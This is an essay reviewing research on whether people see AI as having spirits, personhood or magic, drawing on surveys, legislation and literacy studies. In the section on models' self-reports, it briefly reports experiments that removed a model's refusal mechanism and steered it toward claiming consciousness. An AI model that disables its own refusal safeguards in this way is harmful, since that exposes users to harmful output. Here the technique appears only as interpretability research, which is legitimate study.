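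In the United States, belief in machine spirits is associated more with concern for AIs than with fear of them. People with stronger techno-animist beliefs were much more likely to think it will be necessary to campaign for AI rights (a correlation of 0.55). They also saw slightly less threat in AI (−0.13) and were slightly less in favour of bans (−0.12). The question about campaigning asked for a forecast, and someone can expect cruelty without objecting to it, but of the forecasts this one comes closest to a moral view.

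Agreement with the two statements averaged 3.07, below the midpoint of 4, so most Americans probably doubt or reject the idea of machine spirits. Techno-animist beliefs were stronger among people who often used AI or read and watched material about it (0.39). Using a chatbot might encourage the belief that it has a spirit, or people who already find the idea attractive might seek out chatbots and science fiction.

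The survey gives weaker evidence that belief in machine spirits is separate from belief in machine minds. Techno-animism correlated at 0.75 with anthropomorphism and at 0.59 with mind perception. Short questionnaires measure beliefs imperfectly, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction, based on each scale's reliability, raises the first correlation to about 0.9. The techno-animism and anthropomorphism scales therefore seem to measure almost the same thing, probably because all four anthropomorphism items in this survey were about machines (robots, computers, AIs and digital simulations).

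The overlap also makes the separate coefficients harder to interpret. If only one belief matters and both scales measure it imperfectly, each scale would pick up some of the belief that the other missed, and each would predict the forecasts separately. Pauketat and colleagues' adjustment for techno-animism in the Corion experiments has the same weakness.

### Does belief in a soul begin with seeing a mind?

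People may believe in machine souls because they first see minds in machines, which would help explain the strong correlation. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026), a theoretical paper in the journal *Religions*, argues for this explanation in detail. It starts from the idea, common in research on religion, that humans evolved to notice other agents too readily, because failing to notice a bear can be fatal, while mistaking a boulder for one does little harm.

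Once people notice an agent, they infer its inner state by asking, with little conscious thought, what would make them behave that way. They read posture and movement in animals, and in a text conversation they can use the speed of replies, turn-taking and what the other side discloses about itself. A patient, attentive chatbot therefore seems to care, because a human who behaved like that probably would. According to the paper, the same process once led people to find spirits in landscapes and animals, and brain areas involved in thinking about other minds are also active in prayer.

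Other findings also fit the idea that belief in souls grows out of mind perception. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that people who are better at reasoning about others' minds are more likely to believe in God. Gray and colleagues found that the characters people credited with souls tended to score higher on both agency and experience. If the idea is right, making a machine seem more sentient should also make it seem more likely to have a soul, and no study could treat the two as fully independent.

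Still, a belief can become separate from what gave rise to it. The needle ceremony suggests that people can honour an object's spirit without seeing a mind in it, and the believer who accepts that a dog suffers sees a mind in the dog but doesn't think it has an immortal soul. The dropped statement about human spirits is also evidence against a simple link between seeing a mind and believing in a spirit, because nearly everyone thinks that humans have minds, yet people disagree about whether humans have spirits. Some other belief must explain that disagreement.

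The 2026 paper also uses "soul" loosely to mean a sense that someone is there and has moral standing. Seeing a soul in this sense is hardly different from seeing a mind, so the conclusion that one leads to the other is partly a matter of definition. The paper stresses that users become attached to chatbots even when they know the chatbots aren't conscious. If so, some users may feel that someone is there and still reject every statement about spirits, and a techno-animism questionnaire would miss them.

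The Corion experiments could provide a more direct test, because participants answered the techno-animism questions after reading the description. If techno-animism scores were higher among those who read that Corion could feel, the description probably raised the scores.

There is little evidence about belief in God. *Perception of Souls in Technology* (Lugo and Rutchick, 2018), a conference poster, reports that people who believed in God saw machines as more lifelike than other people did. The published abstract gives no sample size or statistics. It also uses "soul" for intelligence and other qualities of living things, so the participants may not have believed that machines have souls in the religious sense. In the 2022 survey, having a religion made almost no difference to whether people expected future AIs to have minds or thought that fairness applies to them. Belonging to a religion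 is not the same as believing in God, but the survey result gives little reason to expect religious people in general to favour machines.

### Japan and the United States

Writers often attribute Japan's supposed fondness for robots to its animist traditions. This explanation assumes that Japanese people are more likely to believe machines have spirits, and that this belief makes them like robots more. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true.

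It is doubtful that Japanese people are even especially fond of robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in seven countries in 2007 and found that the American participants were the most positive, while the Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype would suggest. The comparison is nearly twenty years old, and it measured attitudes to robots, so it can't show who believed in machine spirits. But it is a good reason not to use Japanese culture to explain this supposed fondness.

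Animist traditions may affect how people act on their sense of a presence in things more than how strongly they sense it. *'Turing Animism' and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* argues that people everywhere sense such presences, and that animist societies have customs for dealing with them, such as rules about respect, obligation and moderation. In Japan, the owner of a broken Aibo robot dog can take it to a temple. An American owner who feels the same may have no accepted way to say goodbye and may keep quiet about it. To an observer, the Japanese owner would seem to believe more strongly, even though both feel the same.

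The paper also suggests that people without such customs are more at risk of becoming dependent on chatbots. This claim is still theoretical. Testing it would require comparing chatbot users with and without such customs who are equally lonely and use chatbots equally often.

Translation makes comparisons between countries harder. The Japanese word *kokoro* can mean heart, mind or spirit, while *tamashii* is closer to the English "soul". If a Japanese questionnaire asked whether robots have *kokoro*, people who answered yes might mean only that robots seem to have feelings. The choice of word could then create an apparent difference between the countries.

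### Language models' answers about themselves

Researchers have also asked language models separate questions about sentience, souls and personhood. In two 2026 papers, Kim, Street and colleagues altered the internal workings of three small models and recorded how their answers changed. The questions defined each term, for example by linking sentience to pleasure and pain, a soul to a non-physical or immortal essence, and personhood to a stable identity over time.

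In the earlier paper, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the internal pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of themselves rose by 2.37 for having a soul, 1.82 for sentience and 1.16 for personhood. In the later paper, the researchers also added a pattern associated with claims to be conscious. Averaged over the three models, the ratings rose from 2.35 to 7.43 for having a soul, from 2.12 to 7.02 for sentience and from 1.27 to 6.38 for personhood.

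Some individual models differ from these averages. When the researchers removed the refusal pattern from Gemma-2-9B, its rating of itself as an agent (a being whose beliefs and desires explain its actions) rose from 0.05 to 3.37, while its ratings for sentience, soul and personhood stayed below 0.4. The unmodified Llama-3-8B rated itself 5.86 for having a soul but only 2.64 for being a person.

Belief in God had the least consistent connection with the other answers. In the earlier paper it rose more than any of the self-ratings, but in the later one it rose only from 4.58 to 5.01, on a scale that the paper describes in two different ways. In Gemma-2-2B it did not change, although that model's rating for having a soul rose from 1.36 to 7.80.

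These results from models are not evidence about what people believe. A model learns from text that people wrote, so its answers may reflect which words tend to appear together, and further training then changes those answers. They can also differ greatly from people's answers. The unaltered models gave animals an average of 4.04 out of 10 for mental traits such as emotions and free will, while 500 US residents who answered the same questions gave them 6.25. The results may still suggest what to ask people. In the models, ratings for sentience, soul and personhood usually rose together, so a survey that asked about only one of the three could not show which belief had changed.

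## The belief that an AI is a person

Many people who would not say that a chatbot has a soul might still call it a person. They could mean that it matters morally, that the law should recognise it, or only that talking to it feels like talking to someone. Researchers therefore need to know which meaning people have in mind, and the first is already a moral judgement.

### Three senses of "person"

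In the moral sense, a person is a being with claims on us, such as a claim not to be owned, or killed for convenience. In the legal sense, a person is a holder of rights and duties who can own property, make contracts or go to court. In the everyday sense, a person is someone rather than something, with an identity that lasts from one day to the next. An adult human is normally a person in all three senses, so people rarely have to say which they mean until they discuss a less typical case.

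| | Moral sense | Legal sense | Everyday sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | No, on most views: closing it may wrong its workers or owners, but not the company | Yes: it owns property and people can sue it | No, though people talk about what it "wants" |
| A newborn | Yes | Yes: it can inherit money, though it has no duties yet | Yes, certainly to its parents |
| A dog | In part: it has a claim against cruelty, but people buy and sell it | No: the law protects it but treats it as property | Yes, to its owner |
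| A companion chatbot | Disputed | No | To some users |

The chatbot is a difficult case even in the everyday sense of "person", because it isn't obvious what the person would be. It could be the character, the record of one user's conversations, or the underlying model, which also produces the companions of thousands of other users. If the company replaces the model but keeps the name and the record, one user may feel that nothing has changed and another may feel that a friend has gone.

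### Why autonomy and sentience are not enough

Legal personhood is the kind least connected to what a thing can do or feel. A company is a legal person although it feels nothing, and so is a newborn with hardly any autonomy. A dog feels and makes choices but isn't a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the "fictional" personhood of companies from the non-fictional kind, which belongs to beings with fundamental rights. US states have wide discretion over who or what gets fictional personhood, although a 2021 survey of court decisions found little support among judges for extending it. According to the paper, there is a growing consensus that the usual reasons for considering AI personhood are reasons for the non-fictional kind. Someone who opposes giving chatbots the kind of personhood companies have may therefore have no settled view on whether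 a machine that feels would deserve rights.

Being a person in the everyday sense requires a lasting identity, which neither sentience nor autonomy provides. A being that felt one second of pain and then stopped existing would be sentient but hardly a person. A program that set its own goals but ran as thousands of interchangeable copies, none with any memory, would be autonomous without being a particular person. Conversely, a scripted character that remembers a user's birthday can seem like the same person for years without feeling or choosing anything.

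Sentience comes closest to personhood in the moral sense. Many philosophers think that any being that can suffer has a claim not to suffer needlessly. If they are right, sentience alone is enough for that claim, but not for the further claims of a person. An adult dog governs itself better than a newborn and presumably feels at least as much, yet most people think that only the newborn has those further claims. They must be counting something else, such as what the child will become or the fact that it is human. Anyone who thinks that autonomy gives an unfeeling machine claims on us must also think that self-government deserves respect even when nothing can go well or badly for the machine.

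A participant could therefore accept every word about the sentient and autonomous Corion and still say that Corion is not a person.

### Predicting an attitude from itself

Saying that an AI is a person may simply be a way of expressing concern about how humans treat it. So if a survey found that people who think AIs can be persons are also more concerned about how humans treat them, that alone wouldn't show that the belief causes the concern. Arguments about abortion have the same difficulty. Opponents of abortion often say that a fetus is a person, and that statement alone doesn't show whether the belief led to their moral view or sums it up.

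A questionnaire's wording can make this much worse. Here are three invented questions that a researcher might use to measure personhood, each paired with one that measures moral consideration.

| Meant to measure personhood | Meant to measure moral consideration |
|---|---|
| Maya has the dignity of a person | Maya deserves respect |
| Maya is someone, not something | It is wrong to treat Maya as a mere thing |
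| Maya is the same individual today as it was last month | It would be wrong to delete Maya without a good reason |

The two questions in the first pair are practically the same. In the second pair, "someone, not something" could describe Maya's identity or how people ought to treat it, and each participant will decide which. Only the third pair covers two different things, because a person can think that Maya has a lasting identity and still see nothing wrong with deleting it.

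One badly chosen question can make a personhood scale seem to predict moral consideration. Suppose a scale has two questions about lasting identity and one about dignity, and the answers to all three have equal variance. The identity answers correlate at 0.5 with each other but not at all with the dignity answers or with moral consideration, while the dignity answers correlate at 0.7 with moral consideration. The total personhood score will then correlate at 0.35 with moral consideration. A researcher could report that belief in AI personhood predicts moral concern, even though belief in a lasting identity is uncorrelated with it.

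Personhood is harder to study than belief in machine spirits because calling an AI a person can also be a claim about how it should be treated. Someone can agree that "artificial beings contain a spirit" without taking a position on how to treat them. Researchers can avoid the overlap with moral views by asking only about identity, but then they leave out the moral sense of personhood.

Better questions also don't settle whether the belief or the behavior came first. A user who has confided in an AI companion every evening for months may come to see it as a person because of how they have treated it.

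### Surveys on rights and legal personhood

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by treating answers to questions about AI rights as reactions. The answers show what people want the law to do, but they are poor evidence of what people believe an AI is, since a voter can support legal personhood for companies purely because it is convenient.

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 online participants about 11 rights that future autonomous machines might have. Participants opposed most of them but supported protection against cruel treatment. They became more favourable after reading examples of nonhuman entities that already have rights, or corrections of common misconceptions. Their opinions changed so easily that they probably didn't rest on firm beliefs about what machines are.

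*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, came closer to separating sentience from personhood. Martínez and Winter asked about 1,000 US adults how far the law should protect various groups, and whether each should have legal personhood and standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. The groups included sentient AI, companies, animals, the environment and future people. Only about a third of participants supported personhood or standing for sentient AI in at least some cases, fewer than for any other group. Participants were told to assume that the AI was sentient, so doubts about its feelings can't easily explain the result. But they wanted more legal protection overall for sentient AI than for companies. They apparently saw sentience as a reason to protect something, but a weak reason to make it a legal person.

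Both studies predate ChatGPT. Verasight surveyed 353 people in September 2025 for *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*. Of these, 38 percent said that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, with protections and obligations, and another 8 percent said that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans. But 34 percent said that no AI should have legal rights, however capable it is, and 20 percent were not sure.

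Together, 46 percent supported some kind of rights. In 2021, a third supported personhood or standing, but the difference may not mean that support has grown. Everyone in the newer poll had used AI for mental health or emotional support, and such people may view it unusually favorably. "Limited rights" is also much easier to accept than personhood. Even in this group, very few wanted AI to have rights like those of humans.

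### Ohio's House Bill 469

Legislators sometimes combine sentience and personhood in one declaration. *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025, classifies AI systems in its first operative clause as "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". The next clause denies them any form of legal personhood and prohibits anyone from considering them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Other clauses bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, running companies and bearing liability. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives uses nearly the same wording on sentience and personhood.

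Ohio's legislators can decide whether an AI may own a house, but not whether it feels anything. *Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary for legislators, nevertheless joins the two declarations with "As such", as if the lack of personhood followed from the lack of sentience. But the bill defines a person as any human or any entity with legal personhood in Ohio, except an AI system. Companies qualify without feeling anything, so being nonsentient can't be what rules an AI out.

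Claggett has given several kinds of reasons. He told News From The States that humans differ fundamentally from machines because they are made in the image of God, which is closer to a belief about souls than to one about sentience. He also wants courts to hold a human responsible for harm, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". In WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), he played down the much-mocked ban on marrying chatbots and said the bill was more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

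A poll asking Ohioans whether they support the bill would therefore get the same "yes" from people with quite different beliefs. One might be certain that machines can't feel. Another might think they could, but that only humans bear God's image. A third might have no opinion about machine minds and just want companies to pay for the damage their products do.

The bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page lists three hearings, with supporters from an AI safety group and an AI company and an opponent from TechNet, a technology industry association. Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said after the November 2026 election that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, although legislators have only until mid-December to pass them (News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*).

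Tennessee can enforce its law on AI personhood without taking a view on sentience. The law, which became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person". An earlier draft defined life as what distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, but the Senate's amended version, as reproduced by LegiList, doesn't mention life or feeling.

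In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counts at least nine states whose legislatures have introduced or passed laws that deny AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs by 2024. Rost objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science, so a declaration that turns out to be false would stay in force. In several states, the legislation was hardly about AI. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it excludes AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects, so its sponsor was presumably not responding to a belief that the things on the list have feelings.

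### Asking whether robot minds are real

The law treats a company as a person without anyone having to believe that it is someone. Similarly, users may say that a chatbot is thinking or that it cares because this is a convenient way to talk, while believing that it does neither.

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked people directly whether they think robots' mental states are real. In their pilot study, 66 Swedish speakers, half of them aged 27 or under, chose among three positions. A realist thinks robots really have mental states, an anti-realist thinks they don't, and an agnostic doesn't know. Participants answered once about today's robots and once about robots in principle, including future ones.

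| Position | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Realist: they have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 5% (3 people) | 18% (12) |
| Agnostic: I don't know | 24% (16) | 30% (20) |
| Anti-realist: they lack, or cannot have, thoughts and intentions | 71% (47) | 52% (34) |

The agnostic answers are the most useful part of the result. Most studies don't let participants say they are unsure, and a yes-or-no question would have forced a quarter of these participants to claim a certainty they didn't have. Someone who is unsure may also be considerate to a robot just in case, without believing that it is a person or pretending that it is.

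The increase in openness between the two columns makes sense, but the wording may exaggerate it. In the English translation, the anti-realist statement about today's robots is that they lack "genuine" thoughts and intentions, while the statement about robots in principle omits "genuine". A participant who believes robots have thoughts of a sort could agree with the first and reject the second. "Thoughts and intentions" is also closer to autonomy than to sentience. Thellman and colleagues chose the phrase because "mind" can also refer to feelings, so their figures show little about whether people think robots can feel, and nothing directly about whether people think robots are persons.

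Participants then considered 15 claims, such as that bacteria can think or that consciousness is an illusion, and answered the question about robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 kept their position. Thellman and colleagues take this as a hint that the answers express beliefs, which people can't choose and tend to keep, rather than what philosophers call acceptance, a deliberate policy of treating something as true. The hint is weak because none of the claims was new evidence about robots, so someone with a deliberate policy had no more reason to change it than someone with a belief. The researchers themselves describe the reflection as short and generic.

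### Ten ways to mean "my chatbot is conscious"

Two positions and a "don't know" may still be too few. Peters (2026) observes in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that people can say something without thinking it, and lists ten attitudes that people who say the same sentence might have.

| Attitude | Why someone might say that a chatbot is conscious | Do they think it is true? |
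|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | To attract customers | No |
| Conformist affirmation | It seems to be the expected answer | Not necessarily |
| Allegiance affirmation | To show loyalty to a group, such as a fan forum | Not necessarily |
| Imaginative affirmation | It makes the conversation more enjoyable | Only in imagination |
| Acceptance | As a working rule, for example to avoid harming something that might be conscious | They act on it without judging it true |
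| In-between belief | They sincerely say so, but their automatic reactions don't match | Partly |
| Unbiased belief | The evidence they have points that way | Yes, but they would change their mind |
| Biased belief | They want it to be true and explain away evidence against it | Yes |
| Non-bizarre delusion | They are immovably convinced that it loves them, and this is damaging their life | Yes |
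| Bizarre delusion | They are immovably convinced of something fantastical, such as that it is a god | Yes |

Peters's example of strategic pretence is the company behind Replika. It markets its companion as an "empathetic friend" that cares, but tells users in its help section that Replika is not a sentient being. The order of the list is approximate and comes from philosophical analysis. Peters has no data on how common each attitude is.

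The list is still a serious reason for caution about surveys. The two-thirds of US adults who attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT might include people from nearly every row, and a questionnaire that records only agreement gives them all the same score. People in different rows would also be expected to behave differently. Someone who is giving the expected answer has no reason to be kinder to a chatbot afterwards, but someone who has adopted a precautionary rule does, even without believing that the chatbot is conscious. Surveys have the same problem with "my chatbot is a person", which users can also say for fun, out of loyalty or as a rule for how to behave.

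### Make-believe and the reply to it

There is a good case that much of what people say about machines is make-believe. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of triangles and a circle moving about. Most viewers described the shapes as if they had feelings and motives, but they probably didn't believe a triangle could be afraid. If people describe robots just as automatically, their descriptions alone are no better evidence that they believe what they say.

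Strong emotion toward an AI doesn't prove that someone believes it is a person, either. A theatregoer may cry when a puppet horse dies on stage while knowing throughout that it is a puppet. Similarly, a user can feel sorry for a robot, thank a chatbot or miss an AI companion without believing that it has an inner life. Most participants in the Swedish study flatly denied that today's robots have thoughts, as one would expect if people talk about robot minds much more readily than they believe in them.

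The reply is that a chatbot differs from a puppet. A play ends, and nobody in it answers the audience's questions about their own lives. A companion chatbot discusses the user's real job and marriage, so there is no clear point at which pretending stops. A first-time user may not be pretending at all. Peters points out that people ordinarily infer consciousness from behaviour, so a user who knows little about AI could reasonably come to believe that a chatbot is conscious after a fluent, humanlike conversation with it.

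Some people also act on what they say even when it seriously harms them. Peters describes a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot, having offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save the planet. Peters argues that this is difficult to explain unless the man at least implicitly believed that the chatbot was conscious. It is hard to see what he did as a game. But his offer most clearly suggests a belief that the chatbot could understand him and keep a promise, which requires something like autonomy and a lasting identity. He could have believed this without thinking that the chatbot could feel pleasure or pain.

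Make-believe therefore probably explains a good deal of casual politeness and sympathy, but it doesn't explain the reactions of a minority whose size nobody knows. Behavior won't always distinguish the two groups, since fans also spend money on and cry over characters they know are fictional. It may help to ask about a case in which the user has nothing left to enjoy. Suppose a user loses interest in a companion, and a year later the company deletes it without telling anyone. A user who believed the companion was someone with a life that mattered to it would have reason to think something bad had happened to it, while a user who was only pretending would not.

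## The perception of AI as magical

People can be amazed by an AI without believing, or even pretending, that it is a person. Someone who asks an image generator for a fox reading a newspaper and gets a convincing painting seconds later may find the generator magical and attribute no more feeling to it than to a printer. Perceived magic is the impression that what an AI does is magical. It often comes with awe, the feeling of meeting something that exceeds one's understanding of the world.

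*Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (Cooney and Vinel, 2025) distinguishes three senses of "magic". An experience can be magical because it is moving and memorable, a creature or object because it seems to have supernatural powers, and a performance because it contains a trick. The paper also separates "this feels magical" from "this is magical", and perceived magic concerns the feeling.

Perceived magic depends on the gap between what a system does and what the observer can explain. It therefore differs from a high opinion of the system's ability, and it can fade while that ability stays the same. A satnav finds routes better than almost any driver, but few drivers still find it magical. Perceived magic also differs from the belief that a machine has a soul. An owner may believe that an old robot dog has a spirit and no longer be amazed by anything it does. Perceived magic does not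 require belief in the supernatural either, since people at a magic show know that there is a trick.

Companies also encourage people to see AI as magical. *Imposing AI* (2025) documents how they describe AI features in the language of magic and display them with mauve gradients that people associate with magic. Some users who call an AI magical may just be repeating the advertising.

### People who know less about AI

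The main evidence on perceived magic comes from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In a comparison of countries and six further studies, people with lower AI literacy, meaning less objective knowledge about AI, were usually more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In the paper's survey of 36 executives at a European insurance company, all said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

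The comparison covered 27 countries and measured literacy with an index of AI talent, based on job titles, courses and programming activity. It measured receptivity as the share of people who agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their life easier. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score, or a little under 4 points lower after adjusting for human development. This is the weakest of the seven studies, because the number of AI specialists in a country is a poor guide to what its other residents know.

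In the other six studies, participants took a multiple-choice test. One version had 25 questions that the researchers developed, and the other had 17 that ChatGPT and Claude drafted. The table compares people one standard deviation below the average score with people one standard deviation above it. The gaps are approximate conversions of the published coefficients.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | How much more receptive low scorers were |
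|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | 0.4 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks (1–7) | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements from the country comparison (1–7) | 0.2 |
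| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | 0.4 |
| 7 | About half of 1,006 consumer panel members | The same preference, for ten tasks thought to need human attributes | 0.7 |
| 7 | The other half | The same preference, for ten tasks thought not to need them | −0.5 |

Studies 4 and 5 measured perceived magic by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "AI seems magical", or that it seems supernatural or like wizardry. Study 5 also measured awe, for example by asking whether thinking about AI gives people goosebumps. Low scorers found AI more magical in both studies and felt more awe in Study 5. However, people could agree with some of the statements without feeling wonder. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book title might agree that AI conjures answers "out of thin air" and mean it as a complaint.

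Tully and colleagues conclude that perceived magic and awe explain why people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. The share of the link that magic explains varies between their studies. In Study 4, each extra correct answer on the literacy test went with a fall of 0.10 in receptivity, and only 0.01 to 0.03 of that passed through perceived magic, so most of the link in that study has some other explanation. In Study 5, the path through magic and then awe (0.02 to 0.05) was about as large as the whole link, but the whole link was only 0.04, compared with 0.10 in Study 4.

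### Ability, ethics and fear

People who know little about AI are more receptive to using it, but Tully and colleagues found no evidence that this is because they overestimate its abilities, have fewer ethical doubts or fear it less. In Study 5, people with lower AI literacy thought AI was less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Adjusting for these two beliefs strengthened the link between low literacy and receptivity. Two further groups of about 200 people judged the 26 tasks from Study 6. Those with lower literacy thought it less ethical to let AI do the tasks, and literacy had no detectable relationship with how capable people thought AI was.

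These results are good evidence against explanations based on ethics and fear. They also show that a group can be both more eager to use AI and more afraid of it, so measuring only one of these reactions would be misleading.

The evidence on capability is less conclusive, because the analysis used each person's average over all 26 tasks. Compared with other people, those who know more about AI might think it is worse at recommending a romantic partner but better at predicting how students will perform. These differences would cancel out in the average but could still affect which tasks people want AI to do.

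### Why the task matters

According to Tully and colleagues, AI seems magical when it does something that people think requires a distinctly human attribute, such as emotions, beliefs or a sense of humour. A person who understands pattern matching can see how a program that finds nothing funny might still predict which jokes people will laugh at. Someone who doesn't understand it may conclude that the program has a sense of humour, and be amazed. Neither person has much reason to be amazed by a program that does arithmetic.

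If this is right, the link should weaken for tasks that don't seem to need human attributes, and in Study 6 it did. Study 7 was a stronger test because it assigned participants to one kind of task or the other and took each pair of tasks from the same field. In cooking, for example, one group considered an AI that creates a fusion dish to represent a cultural heritage, and the other considered an AI that scales up a family recipe to feed 75 to 100 people. In healthcare, the tasks were end-of-life counselling and analysing medical test results. Low scorers were more receptive to AI than high scorers for tasks that seem to need human attributes, and less receptive for tasks that don't.

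The reversal rules out the simplest explanation, that people who know less about AI just like it more. It doesn't show that magic is the reason, because neither Study 6 nor Study 7 measured perceived magic. Studies 4 and 5 measured it, but for AI in general. So it is still an assumption that people find an AI counsellor more magical than an AI that analyses test results.

### Attributed feeling and choice

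Tully and colleagues suggest that AI seems magical to people with low AI literacy because they first ascribe human attributes to it. But the researchers never asked participants whether AI can feel or govern itself. The "motivation for autonomy" scale in Study 3 measures participants' own wish to make free choices.

Attributed sentience could therefore explain part of what has been put down to magic. Someone who thinks that an AI understands grief has a reason to accept it as a counsellor, whether or not they are amazed by it. The 17-question literacy test partly measures beliefs of this kind. On the question of which form of intelligence involves emotional understanding and social skills, the only correct answer is human intelligence, so people who credit AI with emotional understanding lose a point. This overlap can't explain everything, because Study 4 found the largest gap using the 25-question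 test, which has no such question. Colombatto and colleagues also found that people who attributed more feeling to a language model took less of its advice, which suggests that attributed sentience doesn't always make people more receptive.

Attributed autonomy may also play a role. The tasks in Study 7 differ in how much discretion they allow, since creating a dish involves making choices while scaling a recipe mostly means following a rule. On the 17-question test, saying that AI systems program themselves also counts as a mistake.

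Other surveys link acceptance of AI to both godlike and human-like impressions of it. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected almost 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans and scored how human-like each made AI seem. Comparing AI to a god and describing it in human-like terms were both among the best predictors of trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. But a god is powerful as well as miraculous, so the metaphor may reflect a high opinion of AI's abilities. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 people and found that those who thought current AI agents have social intelligence were more accepting of them.

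### Does learning about AI break the spell?

Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. That would follow if low AI literacy made people see AI as magical, and seeing it as magical made them want to use it. But in their seven main studies, they measured literacy and perceived magic without experimentally changing either. People who already like AI may be more likely to call it magical, and a mediation analysis can't rule that out.

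Their web appendix reports an experiment that comes closer to a direct test. They asked 1,032 people how likely they would be to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. Half first read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI-generated music, and half about its "practical and efficient" world. The wording made no significant difference to how likely people were to use the AI, or to how strongly that likelihood was linked to AI literacy. Tully and colleagues describe the result as directional support, because the link was significant with the magical wording (a correlation of −0.12) and not with the practical wording (−0.06). But the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance. They also report no check that the magical wording made AI seem more magical, and it may not have. The experiment therefore gives the magic explanation almost no support.

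Researchers can also try to change AI literacy. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had some participants play the part of a language model in training and compared them with a control group. The role-players reported higher AI literacy afterwards (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points among the role-players and by 0.37 in the control group, probably because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations. The extra literacy seems to have made little difference to trust, though people can distrust a tool and still want to use it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a short classroom course changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task. These results suggest that researchers could assign people to literacy training and then measure how magical AI seems to them, although Tully and colleagues considered AI literacy hard to change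 in a short time.

### A reanalysis and some contrary findings

The link between low literacy and AI use is stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data from Study 3 and found the same overall link, but it came mostly from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. The odds of having used one of these tools were 32 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was small and not significant after adjusting for demographics and some other traits, but it was significant with the original study's controls.

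Inouzhe Valdes did not test perceived magic, but it would explain the pattern poorly. Writing seems to need human attributes more than scheduling or sleep monitoring does, so if perceived magic were the explanation, writing assistants should have shown one of the strongest links.

Careless answering could produce part of the pattern, because people who click at random score badly on a test and also report using tools they have never tried. That would distort the results most for rarely used tools, such as the four non-text kinds, each of which 65 to 78 percent of participants said they had never used. Careless answering probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because random clicking would also lower scores on the general knowledge test in Study 3, and the link remained after Tully and colleagues adjusted for those scores.

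Some newer studies find the opposite link. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, people who reported higher AI literacy were more willing to seek out AI agents for themselves. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers who reported higher AI literacy were more tolerant of AI use in writing. These results don't directly contradict Tully and colleagues, because both newer studies asked people to rate their own literacy, and people who use AI every day may well rate themselves highly regardless of how they would score on a test.

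The kind of knowledge may also matter. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable, while skill with AI had little relation to their judgements. Tully and colleagues found that technical knowledge and knowledge of AI's limits and ethics each predicted lower receptivity. All their data predate 2025, and AI may now seem less magical to people who use a chatbot every day.

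### Paranormal belief and AI predictions

Finding AI magical might go together with believing in the supernatural, though it doesn't require it. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read made-up predictions about their own investing. The predictions supposedly came from AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. People who scored one standard deviation higher in paranormal belief rated the AI predictions about 0.4 points more valid on a seven-point scale.

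Paranormal belief predicted belief in the personality-based predictions about as well as it predicted belief in the AI predictions, even though the personality-based ones claim no supernatural source. The link therefore does not show that participants saw AI as a kind of oracle. Paranormal belief may go with a readiness to believe what one is told about oneself. Flattery also had a larger effect than paranormal belief, since participants who got favourable predictions rated them 1.19 points more valid than those who got unfavourable ones.

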